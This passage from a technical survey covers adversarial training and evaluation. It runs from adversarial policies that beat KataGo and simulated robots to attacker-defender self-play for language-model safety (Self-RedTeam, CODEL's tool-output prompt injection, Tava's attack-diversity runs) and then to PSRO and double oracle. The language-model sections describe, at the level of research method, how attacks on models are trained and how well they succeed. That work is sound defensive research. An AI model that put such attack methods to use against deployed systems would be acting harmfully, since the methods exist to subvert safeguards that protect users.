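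Timbers and colleagues measured how far such estimates fall short in games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. In two small games, their neural-network adversaries found between 86% and 97% of it. In a much larger version of two-player poker, they found 99% against a player who acts at random, but only 69% against one who always calls. A search method designed for poker found 65% against the random player and 99% against the one who always calls. A developer should therefore try more than one kind of adversary and report the strongest result. Testing the adversaries on a deliberately weak policy first also shows whether they can find a known weakness.

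Ordinary matches can greatly understate how much a policy can be made to lose. In Leduc poker, a small game, Timbers and colleagues' learned policy lost 0.72 per game to a player trained to approach equilibrium. Their trained adversaries won an average of 2.23 per game against it, and the best possible adversaries would have won 2.39.

A new adversary may fail only because the learner is too strong for a beginner. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore trained the adversary against early checkpoints of its target first, then moved to later ones as its win rate rose. Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, let the adversary train alongside the learners in simulated control tasks so that it doesn't fall behind. The learners don't train against it at this stage, and once they have finished, the researchers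 freeze them and give the adversary extra training. When the learners later adapt to this adversary, a second one keeps learning to exploit them, which tests whether adapting has created new weaknesses.

Results should include the adversary's training budget, because a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness if the adversary had hardly any training. The budget also helps to compare learners. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with one rare losing line is as exploitable as a player who always resigns, but the losing line takes far more training to find.

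*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) measures robustness as the smallest amount of compute that could train an adversary to win a given share of games while using no more computation per move than the learner. A successful attack gives an upper limit on that amount, since another attack might need less. For a win rate of 50%, the learner's own training compute is always an upper limit, because repeating its training would produce an equal opponent. An adversary trained with more compute than the learner may simply be the better player.

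The budget should include every attempt, not only the successful one. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the 680 million to 1.36 billion used to train its target. But they trained five adversaries per target and kept the best, which brings the total to between 7% and 15%, not counting their earlier search for good training settings.

Percentages alone can also be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues report that training their main adversary took 14% of the compute used to train its target, while Tseng and colleagues list 10% for the same adversary because they estimate that the target used more compute. Both papers give about 2,220 GPU-days for the adversary, so the absolute figure is easier to compare.

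### Adversarial policies in robotics and Go

The main experiments with new adversaries date from 2019 to 2024. Gleave and colleagues began with simulated robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line while a blocker tries to stop it. The usual blocker won 47% of games. A blocker trained as an adversary won 86% without standing up, by lying in positions that made the runner fall over.

To find out why this worked, the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner. The runner then won 99% of games against the adversary, but did worse than before against the usual blocker. The adversary had been winning because of what the runner saw, not by physically getting in its way.

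The method's success varied. In sumo, where falling over loses the match, the adversary beat one policy by holding a stable kneeling position, but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others. It also did badly in a version with four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that policies are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what they observe.

They then trained the runner against the frozen adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping it. The improved runner had also forgotten how to play against the usual blocker. Mixing both opponents in training reduced the forgetting, but the usual blocker still won 57% of games, compared with 48% before, and a new adversary could beat that runner too.

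These robots were not especially skilled, so Wang and colleagues tried the method on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. When KataGo played without search, choosing moves without looking ahead, their first adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to end the game too early. After the researchers added a rule to prevent this, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

Another adversary, trained against the protected version of KataGo, learned to draw it into forming a ring of stones, which the adversary then captured. This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Amateur players could beat the adversary, so it was exploiting a specific weakness instead of playing Go well.

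KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The old adversary soon won almost no games. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games against the updated program searching 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continued training on these positions. The second was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, the program trained while the adversary was frozen, playing 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the frozen program. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer.

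| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
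| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is high because the transformer had relatively little training and the adversary's total includes the cost of the older adversary it started from. The extra training for this attack took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer. Before that, the older adversary had won only 2.5% of games against the transformer, at 512 positions per move. A low loss rate against a held-out opponent can therefore hide a weakness that the opponent could learn to exploit.

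The nine-round defence would have looked successful in a cross-play matrix. With at least a modest amount of search, each version of the program usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and it quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against. The adversaries also beat earlier versions of the program, so the two sides weren't cycling through the same strategies. The final program beat every adversary it had trained against but often lost to new ones. It had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the version it started from.

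The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Nearly all the reliable attacks used rings of stones in different arrangements, and a human player can easily counter each one. The program had learned to stop particular versions of the attack without learning the general principle. Tseng and colleagues think training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

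In the attempted repairs, both in the blocking game and over the nine rounds of Go, the learner became good at beating a frozen adversary but remained vulnerable to a new one. The earlier defeats of KataGo and the robots don't show what goes wrong with frozen opponents, because both originally trained by self-play.

More recent results with language models look better for the defender, but the test was less demanding. After training CoER, Zhang and colleagues froze the defender and continued training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% (seven successful attacks), and then fell back. This attacker started from a checkpoint that had already trained alongside earlier defenders, so it may have kept searching among similar attacks. Its low starting success rate also gave it very few successes to learn from. Training a new attacker against weaker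 checkpoints of the defender first, as Wang and colleagues did in Go, would be a stronger test.

Repeated attempts also succeeded in more cases. Across 1,187 cases, a single attempt succeeded in 0.25%, while at least one of eight attempts by four earlier attackers succeeded in 4.97%. If each of the eight had independently had a 0.25% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 2% of cases.

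### What to report

A developer who claims that a learner can cope with opponents outside its pool should report the following:

- The number of separate training runs, with the spread of results between them. CoER's main results average three evaluation seeds, but all three test the same trained defender, so they can't show how much a second training run would differ.
- The total compute for each method under comparison, including the cost of training the pool. The methods should have equal budgets, or the developer should compare checkpoints that have used the same amount.
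- How many test opponents the learner had never met and how the developer made them. None of them should have helped to produce training data or select the checkpoint.
- The average result across opponents, the worst result against any one of them, and performance on the ordinary task. If opponents can try repeatedly, the results should include the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeds.
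- The new adversary's win rate at several stages of its training, so that readers can see whether it was still improving when training stopped. Its budget should include failed attempts, the search for good settings and any earlier training it started from, along with the computation each side uses per move.
- The number of games behind each percentage. An adversary that wins none of 50 games could still have a true win rate of about 6%.

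## Judging what a learning opponent adds: experiments with language models

In the StarCraft experiments, the teams that faced learning opponents also trained five times as long as those that faced the frozen mixture, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the learning. A better design repeats one training procedure and changes only whether one side keeps learning. Several recent experiments with language models do this, but what they test depends on which side they freeze. Freezing the attacker tests whether a learning attacker produces a safer defender, while freezing the defender tests whether a learning defender keeps the attacks varied. Variety matters because a defender practises only on the attacks it meets.

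### Freezing the attacker

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* uses one language model as both attacker and defender, in a method called Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrites a starting prompt, which is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and the defender answers the rewritten prompt. A separate judge model labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker also gains if the defender refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. Every update trains the same weights on experience from both roles.

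For comparison, the researchers trained a defender-only model on a fixed dataset of attacks. It quickly became almost perfectly harmless against those attacks, but it usually did worse than the self-play defender on attacks from other sources. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first three columns show the share of attacks that succeeded on three safety benchmarks, and the last shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers over GPT-4o's on ordinary requests.

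| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Defender-only | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Defender-only with extra fine-tuning | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play with extra fine-tuning | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

The extra fine-tuning used answers from the original model to preserve conversational quality. It also weakened the safety gains from self-play, and on DAN it removed the difference between the two arms. When both arms had the extra fine-tuning, the researchers reported an additional improvement from self-play of about 17%, averaged over all the safety benchmarks. They average their training curves over three runs but give single values in the benchmark comparison.

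Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than defender-only training, because the model also had to write the attacks and then trained on 50% more samples. It needed no extra GPU memory, since the same weights were used for both roles. With the extra fine-tuning, both methods took about three and a half hours on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so longer training is unlikely to fully explain the gain.

The arms also differ in other ways. The self-play model learned to write attacks as well as resist them, and practice in one role may have helped it in the other. It also met new attacks throughout training, whereas the defender-only model kept drawing on the same dataset. A third arm could separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of this variety by training a new defender on a frozen collection of every attack from a self-play run. If the new defender did as well as the defender from that run, the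 benefit would come from varied attacks, and the attacker wouldn't need to respond to the defender during training.

The researchers also tested the Qwen model against three automated methods that adapt their attacks to the target. After self-play and the extra fine-tuning, the methods' success rates fell from 76% to 66%, from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%. These figures compare the model only with itself before training, so they don't show how much of the improvement required a learning attacker.

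Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, tracked the effect of freezing the attacker over successive rounds. Their defender is a language model that uses tools, and the attacker places instructions in the text that a tool returns, as in the CoER experiments. The attacker is a language model, GLM-5.2, whose weights never change, even in the arm where it "learns". A search procedure guides it by recording which attacks have worked and building on them. In each round, the search produces 15 attacks for each task, and the defender then trains on the results. A full run takes about 14 hours on eight GPUs, and the attacker calls cost roughly $20, so an adaptive attacker can be cheap if it doesn't need training.

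In the frozen arm, the attacker used only the fixed set of attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for such agents. Its success rate fell by about 89% within three rounds, from 0.404 to 0.045, and reached zero six rounds later. When the attacker could adapt, its success rate took nine rounds to fall by the same proportion, from 0.294 in the first round to 0.032 in the tenth. Yang and colleagues conclude that the defender learns nearly all it can from a fixed attack set in the early rounds.

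These curves measure success with different attacks, so they can't show which defender is better. In a separate test that compared the two on AgentDojo tasks kept out of training, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the defender trained on the fixed set and 4.2% against the one trained with the adaptive attacker. The second defender also completed more of its tasks safely under attack, 83.1% compared with 76.2%. The test attacks presumably resembled those in the fixed set, which should have favoured the defender trained on it. Yang and colleagues average their main benchmark results over three repeats, but don't give the number of runs for the round-by-round curves.

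By the tenth round, even the adaptive attacker had almost stopped finding successful attacks, so the defender had little more to learn from it. Other methods could still find weaknesses in the defender, as 8.1% and 12.4% of attacks succeeded on two benchmarks whose attacks adapt to the defence under test. Yang and colleagues compare those results with other published defences, not with their own frozen-attacker arm.

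### Fixed opponents in language games

Freezing one side can also affect skills unrelated to attack or defence. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play noughts and crosses, a very small version of poker and a negotiation game, then tested them on mathematics and science questions. In the self-play arm, one model played both sides. In the other arms, the model being trained played against either a random opponent or one of two frozen language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

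Self-play on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it to 39.7%. Training against the random opponent collapsed. Training against the frozen language models helped at first, but the gains levelled off and were smaller than those from self-play.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and cite the win rates during training as confirmation.

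| Training step | Win rate against frozen Gemini | Self-play win rate against its own copy from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

They read the rise to 62.5% as a sign that the learner was exploiting Gemini, a static opponent, and the steady rate near 50% as a sign that the opponent remained challenging. But a learner that was genuinely improving would also win more often against Gemini, and 62.5% is far below the near-perfect win rate that usually signals overfitting to an opponent.

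The self-play figures are just as hard to interpret. A 51.7% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 12 Elo points. If the model gained that much in each of the 23 intervals of 16 steps between steps 16 and 384, and the gains added up as Elo assumes, its final version would score about 83% against the version from step 16. But a model cycling through the same strategies could also beat each recent copy 51.7% of the time without getting stronger overall. Playing every checkpoint against every other would show which happened. The benchmark scores are therefore better evidence for self-play than the win rates are.

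The three win rates against Gemini may also each come from only a few games, since all are exact multiples of one-eighth. Liu and colleagues report each rate as a single figure.

Another disadvantage for the Gemini arm was that its learner was winning no games at step 16. A self-play opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so part of the benefit of self-play may come from even matches rather than from the opponent's learning. Self-play also lets the model train on both players' moves, while a game against Gemini provides only the learner's own. The self-play model would therefore get about twice as much practice from the same number of games.

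A learning opponent was not enough by itself to produce the gains, because self-play also needed a change to the learning algorithm. Suppose the first player wins 60% of games and there are no draws. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average reward is 0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second. If the algorithm compares every reward with the overall average of zero, it tends to reinforce the first player's answers and discourage the second player's, regardless of their quality. Liu and colleagues instead subtract a separate running average for each role in each game. With this change, the model's benchmark average rose from 40% to 47%. Without it, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning, and its benchmark average fell from 44% to 40%.

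### Freezing the defender

Self-RedTeam also has an attacker-only arm, in which the attacker learns while the defender stays fixed. The researchers had GPT-4o sort the attacks from this arm and from self-play into a list of 35 tactics.

| | Frozen defender | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks using the most common tactic | 86.3% | Under 30% |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

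If the attacker in the frozen arm had spread its other 13.7% of attacks evenly over six tactics, its effective number of tactics would be 1.9. With self-play the number was 4.6, more than twice as high but still small compared with the 35 tactics on the list.

Other measurements gave similar results. When the researchers compared embeddings, self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than attacks trained against the frozen defender. Over three training runs, diversity stayed high with self-play but steadily fell with the frozen defender. The attacker trained against the frozen defender also kept returning to the same few subjects, even when its starting prompts were about something else, so some of its success came from changing the task.

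The researchers also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. The original model's perplexity was 8.6 on attacks from the frozen arm and 24.7 on attacks from self-play. The researchers take this difference as evidence of new strategies, but awkward or incoherent wording would also raise perplexity, so the tactic counts are more informative.

In standard Self-RedTeam, each role writes private reasoning before its public message. When the researchers removed this step but kept self-play, the attacks were less diverse than in any other arm, including the one with a frozen defender. The defender was still learning, so a learning defender alone was not enough to keep the attacks varied.

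Yang and colleagues also froze the defender while their search-based attacker adapted. The attacker's success rate rose from 0.273 to 0.662, which shows that it could find weaknesses, but they don't report whether the attacks became more alike.

### Twelve iterations and twenty-four

Evidence from longer training casts doubt on the idea, suggested by the Self-RedTeam results, that a learning defender can keep attacks varied indefinitely. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reported a loss of diversity even with both sides learning, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reproduced it in three runs with different seeds. In those runs, attack diversity retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 after 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, where 1 means that the attacks on each task are as varied as before training.

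Retention declined unevenly. In one run, it rose to 1.66 after the second update before falling, and after eight updates the three runs were at 1.08, 0.84 and 0.79. Chris Tava, who ran the experiment, ended it after seeing results from late in training, so the final confidence intervals may be too optimistic. The experiment also had no frozen-defender arm, so it couldn't show whether the learning defender had caused the decline, slowed it or made no difference.

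Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, added that comparison, training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to attack a smaller model, Phi-4-mini-instruct. The defender was updated once after every two attacker iterations in the co-trained arm and never in the frozen arm. A third arm kept the learning defender but halved the attacker's learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Tava ran each arm once, using the same seed for all three.

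After every iteration, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful behaviours that it hadn't trained on. The original, untrained defender answered them in every arm, so the success rates below are comparable.

| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Co-trained, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention, iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retention, iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
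| Attacks that succeeded, iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded, iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |
| First iteration with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |

At iteration 12, the frozen arm had lost half its diversity and the co-trained arm about a tenth. By iteration 24, the two were almost level. Diversity in the frozen arm reached its lowest value, 0.427, at iteration 15 and then recovered slightly, while diversity in the co-trained arm kept falling. The learning defender appears to have delayed the loss of diversity by about six iterations without preventing it.

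Tava had planned to stop at iteration 12 but continued after seeing the results. Those results alone would have supported the claim that a learning defender largely preserves diversity. The later results are exploratory, but they show how much the conclusion depends on when training stops.

Comparing arms at the same iteration also fails to separate diversity from progress, because an attacker that has learned little is less likely to have narrowed its attacks. Tava therefore compared checkpoints with similar success rates. Among those where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.93 with co-training, 0.68 with the frozen defender and 0.75 with the half learning rate. At success rates of 70% or more, it was 0.55 with co-training and 0.51 with the frozen defender. The learning defender seems to have preserved diversity at moderate success rates, but hardly at all once most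 attacks succeeded. Each arm had only one to four checkpoints in the 40% to 50% range.

### How a success-only reward could narrow attacks

Tava's proposed explanation starts with the reward, which is 1 if the judge marks an attack as successful and 0 otherwise. The attacker gets nothing extra for trying a different approach. In the last six iterations of the co-trained arm, training attacks with the most common opening words had a small advantage, with 62% succeeding compared with 52% of the others.

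A simplified calculation shows how much such an advantage can matter. Suppose one pattern makes up 10% of attacks, and each update multiplies every pattern's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The odds of the favoured pattern grow by a factor of 0.62/0.52 = 1.19 per update. After 24 updates it makes up 88% of attacks, although the other patterns still succeed 52% of the time. The real training algorithm is more complicated, so this calculation can't predict what a particular attacker will do, but it shows that a fixed defender and a success-only reward are enough to narrow the range of attacks.

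This is the pull towards a single best response described earlier. A defender that keeps learning could reverse it by getting better at resisting the common pattern until other attacks worked better.

In Tava's co-trained arm, the defender didn't manage to block recently successful attacks. An attack was about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous iteration had succeeded. If defender updates blocked recent successes, this advantage should have shrunk after each update. It was 14.1 points after an update and 12.7 points when the defender hadn't changed, a difference smaller than the margin of error. The frozen arm had nearly the same overall advantage.

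The way the algorithm compares attacks can strengthen the effect early in training, because a single lucky success has a large influence on the attacker. If one attack out of 16 succeeds, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the successful attack gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242 = 3.9. If eight succeed, each gets an advantage of 1. In the three earlier runs, groups with one success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive advantage over the first three updates, but 2% to 8% over the last three. Diversity kept falling after their influence had faded, so rare successes can't be the whole explanation.

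Successful attacks were also more similar to each other than attacks in general. Across the three new arms, the average distance between successful attacks was 7% to 30% smaller than between all valid attacks on the same behaviours. This was true from the first iteration, and in all 72 updates of the earlier runs.

The evidence for the full explanation is still indirect. Tava didn't measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more probable, and no arm used a different reward. In the three earlier runs, a type of attack that was overrepresented among the successes didn't reliably become more common in the next iteration (correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). The correlations were higher in the new arms, at 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30, but each comes from a single run. Repeated practice may also make a common type of attack more effective, in which case part of its advantage would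 result from the narrowing. The source of the remaining advantage is also unclear, because one classifier judged every attack and may have favoured certain styles.

### Opponent, reward, step size and training length

Learning opponents differ in how much they train. In Self-RedTeam, each update trains all the weights of a model that plays both roles, so the defender changes as often as the attacker. Tava's defender changed only after every second attacker iteration, each time through about 12 small optimisation steps on a limited set of added weights. By the later updates, the defender had learned to prefer the training refusals to the harmful answers, yet 57% to 65% of new training attacks still succeeded in the last four iterations. A defender that trained more between attacker updates might delay narrowing for longer, or might stop it, but neither experiment tests this.

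The two experiments also measure different kinds of variety. Self-RedTeam's figures compare attacks on different starting prompts, while diversity retention compares repeated attacks on the same behaviour. An attacker could therefore respond differently to each prompt but write nearly the same attack every time it received that prompt. This difference can't fully reconcile the results, because in Tava's co-trained arm the average distance between attacks on different behaviours also fell, from 0.232 to 0.136.

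CODEL's search rewards attacks that succeed and that take longer to change the agent's behaviour. When Yang and colleagues removed the reward for delay but kept the adaptive attacker, attacks succeeded against the resulting defender 7.0% of the time, compared with 9.7% with a fixed attack set and 4.2% with the full method. If these differences are reliable, about half the benefit came from letting the attacker adapt and half from rewarding delay.

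The defender's reward mattered even more. Without the part that penalised unsafe actions, attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time. Without the part that rewarded progress on the user's task, they succeeded 11.9% of the time, and the share of tasks completed safely under attack fell from 83.1% to 49.2%. If an experiment changes the reward and unfreezes the opponent at the same time, readers could easily attribute the result to the wrong change. In Self-RedTeam, for example, the attacker, unlike Tava's, is also rewarded for keeping the intent of its starting prompt. That may help explain why Self-RedTeam's self-play attacks remained more varied.

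Tava's half-learning-rate arm tests the effect of step size. It ended with the most diversity but the lowest success rate. At matched success rates between 40% and 60%, it was less diverse than the arm with the full learning rate, so smaller steps seem mainly to have slowed the attacker. The arm's retention was steady at about 0.7 over the last four iterations, so it is unclear whether it would eventually have fallen to the level of the other arms.

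Large updates may also have affected the early results. Tava tracked how far each update moved the attacker from its original model, using a measure that usually stayed below 3. In the frozen arm, it reached 192 in the first update and 2,562 in the second. The co-trained arm had a smaller spike of 390 in its second update, and the half-learning-rate arm had no large spikes. The arms with larger early spikes also narrowed sooner, so the frozen arm's first two updates may have caused part of its early narrowing. But the half-learning-rate arm narrowed too, so large updates aren't necessary for narrowing.

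Longer attacks account for some of the measured decline. By iteration 24, average length had grown from 221 characters to between 311 and 418. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention rose to 0.68 with co-training, 0.57 with the frozen defender and 0.84 with half the learning rate. On a new set of attacks from the same final attackers, the length-adjusted figures were 0.54, 0.62 and 0.82, in the same order. The co-trained and frozen arms swapped order between the two sets, so neither was clearly more diverse at the end.

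With one seed per arm, chance could also explain much of the contrast at iteration 12. The co-trained and frozen arms had identical settings until the first defender update, but their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. The new co-trained run was also the most diverse of the four runs with a learning defender. Its retention at iteration 12 was 0.891, compared with 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 in the three earlier runs. Averaging all four gives 0.76, which reduces the gap to the frozen arm from about 0.40 to 0.27.

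Tava notes that the frozen result is three standard deviations below this average, but four runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary. If retention is normally distributed across seeds, a 95% prediction interval for a fifth run with a learning defender is 0.44 to 1.08, which includes the frozen arm's 0.496. At iteration 24, the same calculation gives 0.47 to 0.74, which includes both the frozen arm's 0.519 and the half-learning-rate arm's 0.705. The confidence intervals in Tava's results don't capture this uncertainty, because they reflect variation between harmful behaviours within a single run.

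All four co-trained runs lost more than a third of their diversity, which is the strongest evidence that a learning defender doesn't prevent narrowing. It is less certain that a learning defender delays narrowing, although Self-RedTeam's three-run curves also show attacks narrowing sooner with a frozen defender. If runs continue to vary as much as these four did, three seeds per arm would probably be enough to confirm a gap of 0.27 at iteration 12. Adding a frozen arm and a co-trained arm that both reward attacks for differing from each other would test whether the original reward causes the narrowing.

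## Replacing opponents in steps

Developers can also freeze the opponents while the learner trains against them, then update the pool of opponents and begin another phase. Within a phase, the learner has an ordinary learning problem, and after each update it meets opponents that respond to what it has learned. These methods differ in which policies enter the pool, how often the learner meets each one, and how long a phase lasts.

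### Sampling old checkpoints

The cheapest source of new opponents is the training run itself:

1. Save a copy of each policy at regular intervals.
2. At the start of each episode, draw the opponent from the saved copies.
3. Update the learner on the results, leaving the copies unchanged.
4. Add the updated policy to the pool and repeat.

Bansal and colleagues first trained each agent against only the latest version of its opponent, in a race where two four-legged bodies start face to face and each tries to reach the far side first. One agent improved faster early in training, and the other had few wins to learn from and never caught up. The researchers then trained each agent against randomly chosen past versions of its opponent, some of which were weak enough to beat, and training became more stable.

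They then used sumo to test how old the opponents should be. At version v, the program chose opponents from versions δv to v with equal probability. With δ = 0.5, for example, a learner at version 4,000 faced versions 2,000 to 4,000. Agents trained with four different values of δ then fought each other, using two-legged bodies (humanoids) or four-legged ones (ants). Some of these matches ended in ties.

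| Opponents during training | Humanoid: won / lost | Ant: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% / 53% | 34% / 41% |
| Latest fifth of the history (δ = 0.8) | 40% / 40% | 36% / 42% |
| Latest half (δ = 0.5) | 63% / 17% | 36% / 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% / 54% | 50% / 32% |

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the results differ between the two bodies because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, while an untrained ant in a small ring is still a reasonable opponent. Training against the latest version gave the lowest win rate with both bodies, but the evidence against it is weaker than that ranking implies, because humanoids trained on the whole history lost just as often and three of the four groups of ants did about equally well. The averages also come from policies saved at different points in training, so they don't show how much the results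 would vary between runs.

The window also controls how quickly the learner meets new tactics. At version 5,000, the latest 100 versions make up 2% of opponents if the program draws from the whole history, 4% if it draws from the latest half and 10% if it draws from the latest fifth.

A pool of opponents from one run can still be too narrow. Bansal and colleagues found that, after very long training, some policies were good against their own opponents but not against opponents from other random seeds. They therefore trained three sumo policies together, each facing current and past versions of all three. For comparison, they trained three policies separately by self-play, then took the policy with the highest training reward from each group and played the two against each other. The humanoid policy from the joint group did significantly better, while the two ant policies were about equal.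 Both groups had three policies, so the humanoid's advantage didn't come from having more candidates to choose from.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, also gives every past policy equal weight. But each policy it adds is a full best response to the equal mixture of all the earlier ones, and it is this mixture that approaches equilibrium.

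Suppose a rock-paper-scissors pool starts with "always rock", and each new policy is the best response to the pool's average play so far. If two moves tie for best response, the one that wasn't just added is chosen. The first ten policies are then rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock and paper. On average, this pool plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each. Paper is the best response and earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game, so the pool's exploitability is 0.1.

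With this tie-breaking rule, a pool of n policies has an exploitability of 1/n. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 100 policies, although only three of them are distinct. If each policy requires a reinforcement learning run, most of the runs produce duplicates.

Drawing opponents from the whole history of checkpoints resembles fictitious play, but the convergence guarantee for fictitious play doesn't apply. This is because the learner moves only slightly towards a best response between checkpoints, and developers usually deploy the latest policy instead of the mixture of checkpoints.

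### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, avoids these duplicates by choosing the weights differently. Each player keeps a list of policies, and a payoff table records how every policy on one list does against every policy on the other. The algorithm finds an equilibrium of the small game in that table. It then calls each player's oracle, a routine that returns a best response to the other player's equilibrium mixture, and adds the result to that player's list. It stops when neither player can gain from a new policy.

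In rock-paper-scissors, it needs three policies:

1. Both players start with rock. The table has one cell, containing 0, and the best response to rock is paper.
2. With rock and paper available, the table has four cells. Paper beats rock and ties with itself, so at equilibrium both players always choose paper. The best response is scissors.
3. With all three moves, the table has nine cells and the equilibrium is the even mixture. No response earns more than zero, so the algorithm stops.

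The weights matter at the second step, when the pool contains rock and paper. Against an equal mixture of the two, the best response is paper, which is already in the pool. The equilibrium weights put everything on paper, so the best response is scissors. The table compares the exploitability of three ways to use the growing pool.

| Policies found | Latest policy only | Equal weights (fictitious play) | Equilibrium weights (double oracle) |
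|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | Already stopped |

If each new policy is trained only against the latest one, training cycles through the three moves forever. Training with equilibrium weights reaches the solution fastest, but after two policies the mixture is still as exploitable as the first policy. A developer who had to stop there would have done better with equal weights.

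In large games, nobody can calculate an exact best response. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that trains an approximate best response with reinforcement learning. PSRO also lets the developer choose the rule that sets the weights. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the simple method that failed in the race, equal weights give a form of fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle.

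Double oracle must eventually stop in a finite game because each round adds a new policy, though in the worst case it has to add all of them. It is less clear when PSRO should stop, because if a newly trained response gains nothing, the mixture may be at equilibrium or the training may have failed. If the response does gain something, the amount is a lower bound on the mixture's exploitability, as in the test with a new adversary described earlier. PSRO already trains a response in every round, so repeating this test takes no extra computation.

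Filling in the payoff table takes extra games. With n policies on each side, the table has n² cells, and adding one policy to each side creates 2n + 1 more. Because the policies are frozen, the developer can keep the old results and play only the new pairings. If both players draw on the same pool in a symmetric game, each pair has to play only once, which roughly halves the total.

### Equilibrium weights over a growing set of environments

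Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, adapt PSRO to a contest between policies and environments. A language model, GPT-5.2, writes both as Python programs. The tasks are mazes with locked doors, navigation around obstacles, and driving in a simulated town. Each round has four steps:

1. The language model writes several variants of the latest policy, and the program keeps the one that does best in the newest environment.
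2. Every policy runs in every environment for 100 episodes, which fills a table of success rates.
3. The program calculates the policy weights that give the highest success rate in the worst environment.
4. The language model writes several variants of the newest environment, and the program keeps the one in which the weighted mixture does worst.

Suppose an older policy succeeds 100% of the time in the first environment and 20% in the second, while the latest policy succeeds 40% and 90% of the time. The latest policy alone has a worst result of 40%, and weighting the two policies equally raises this to 55%. The equilibrium maximizes the worst result by putting 38% of the weight on the older policy and 62% on the latest, which gives a success rate of about 63% in both environments.

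Sygkounas and colleagues compared these three choices in environments from outside the training process. The table gives average success rates over two runs of 100 episodes each.

| Test environment | Latest policy only | Equal weights | Equilibrium weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Maze with a door and key | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| Maze with a locked room | 100% | 66% | 100% |
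| Driving in a new town | 62% | 13% | 71% |

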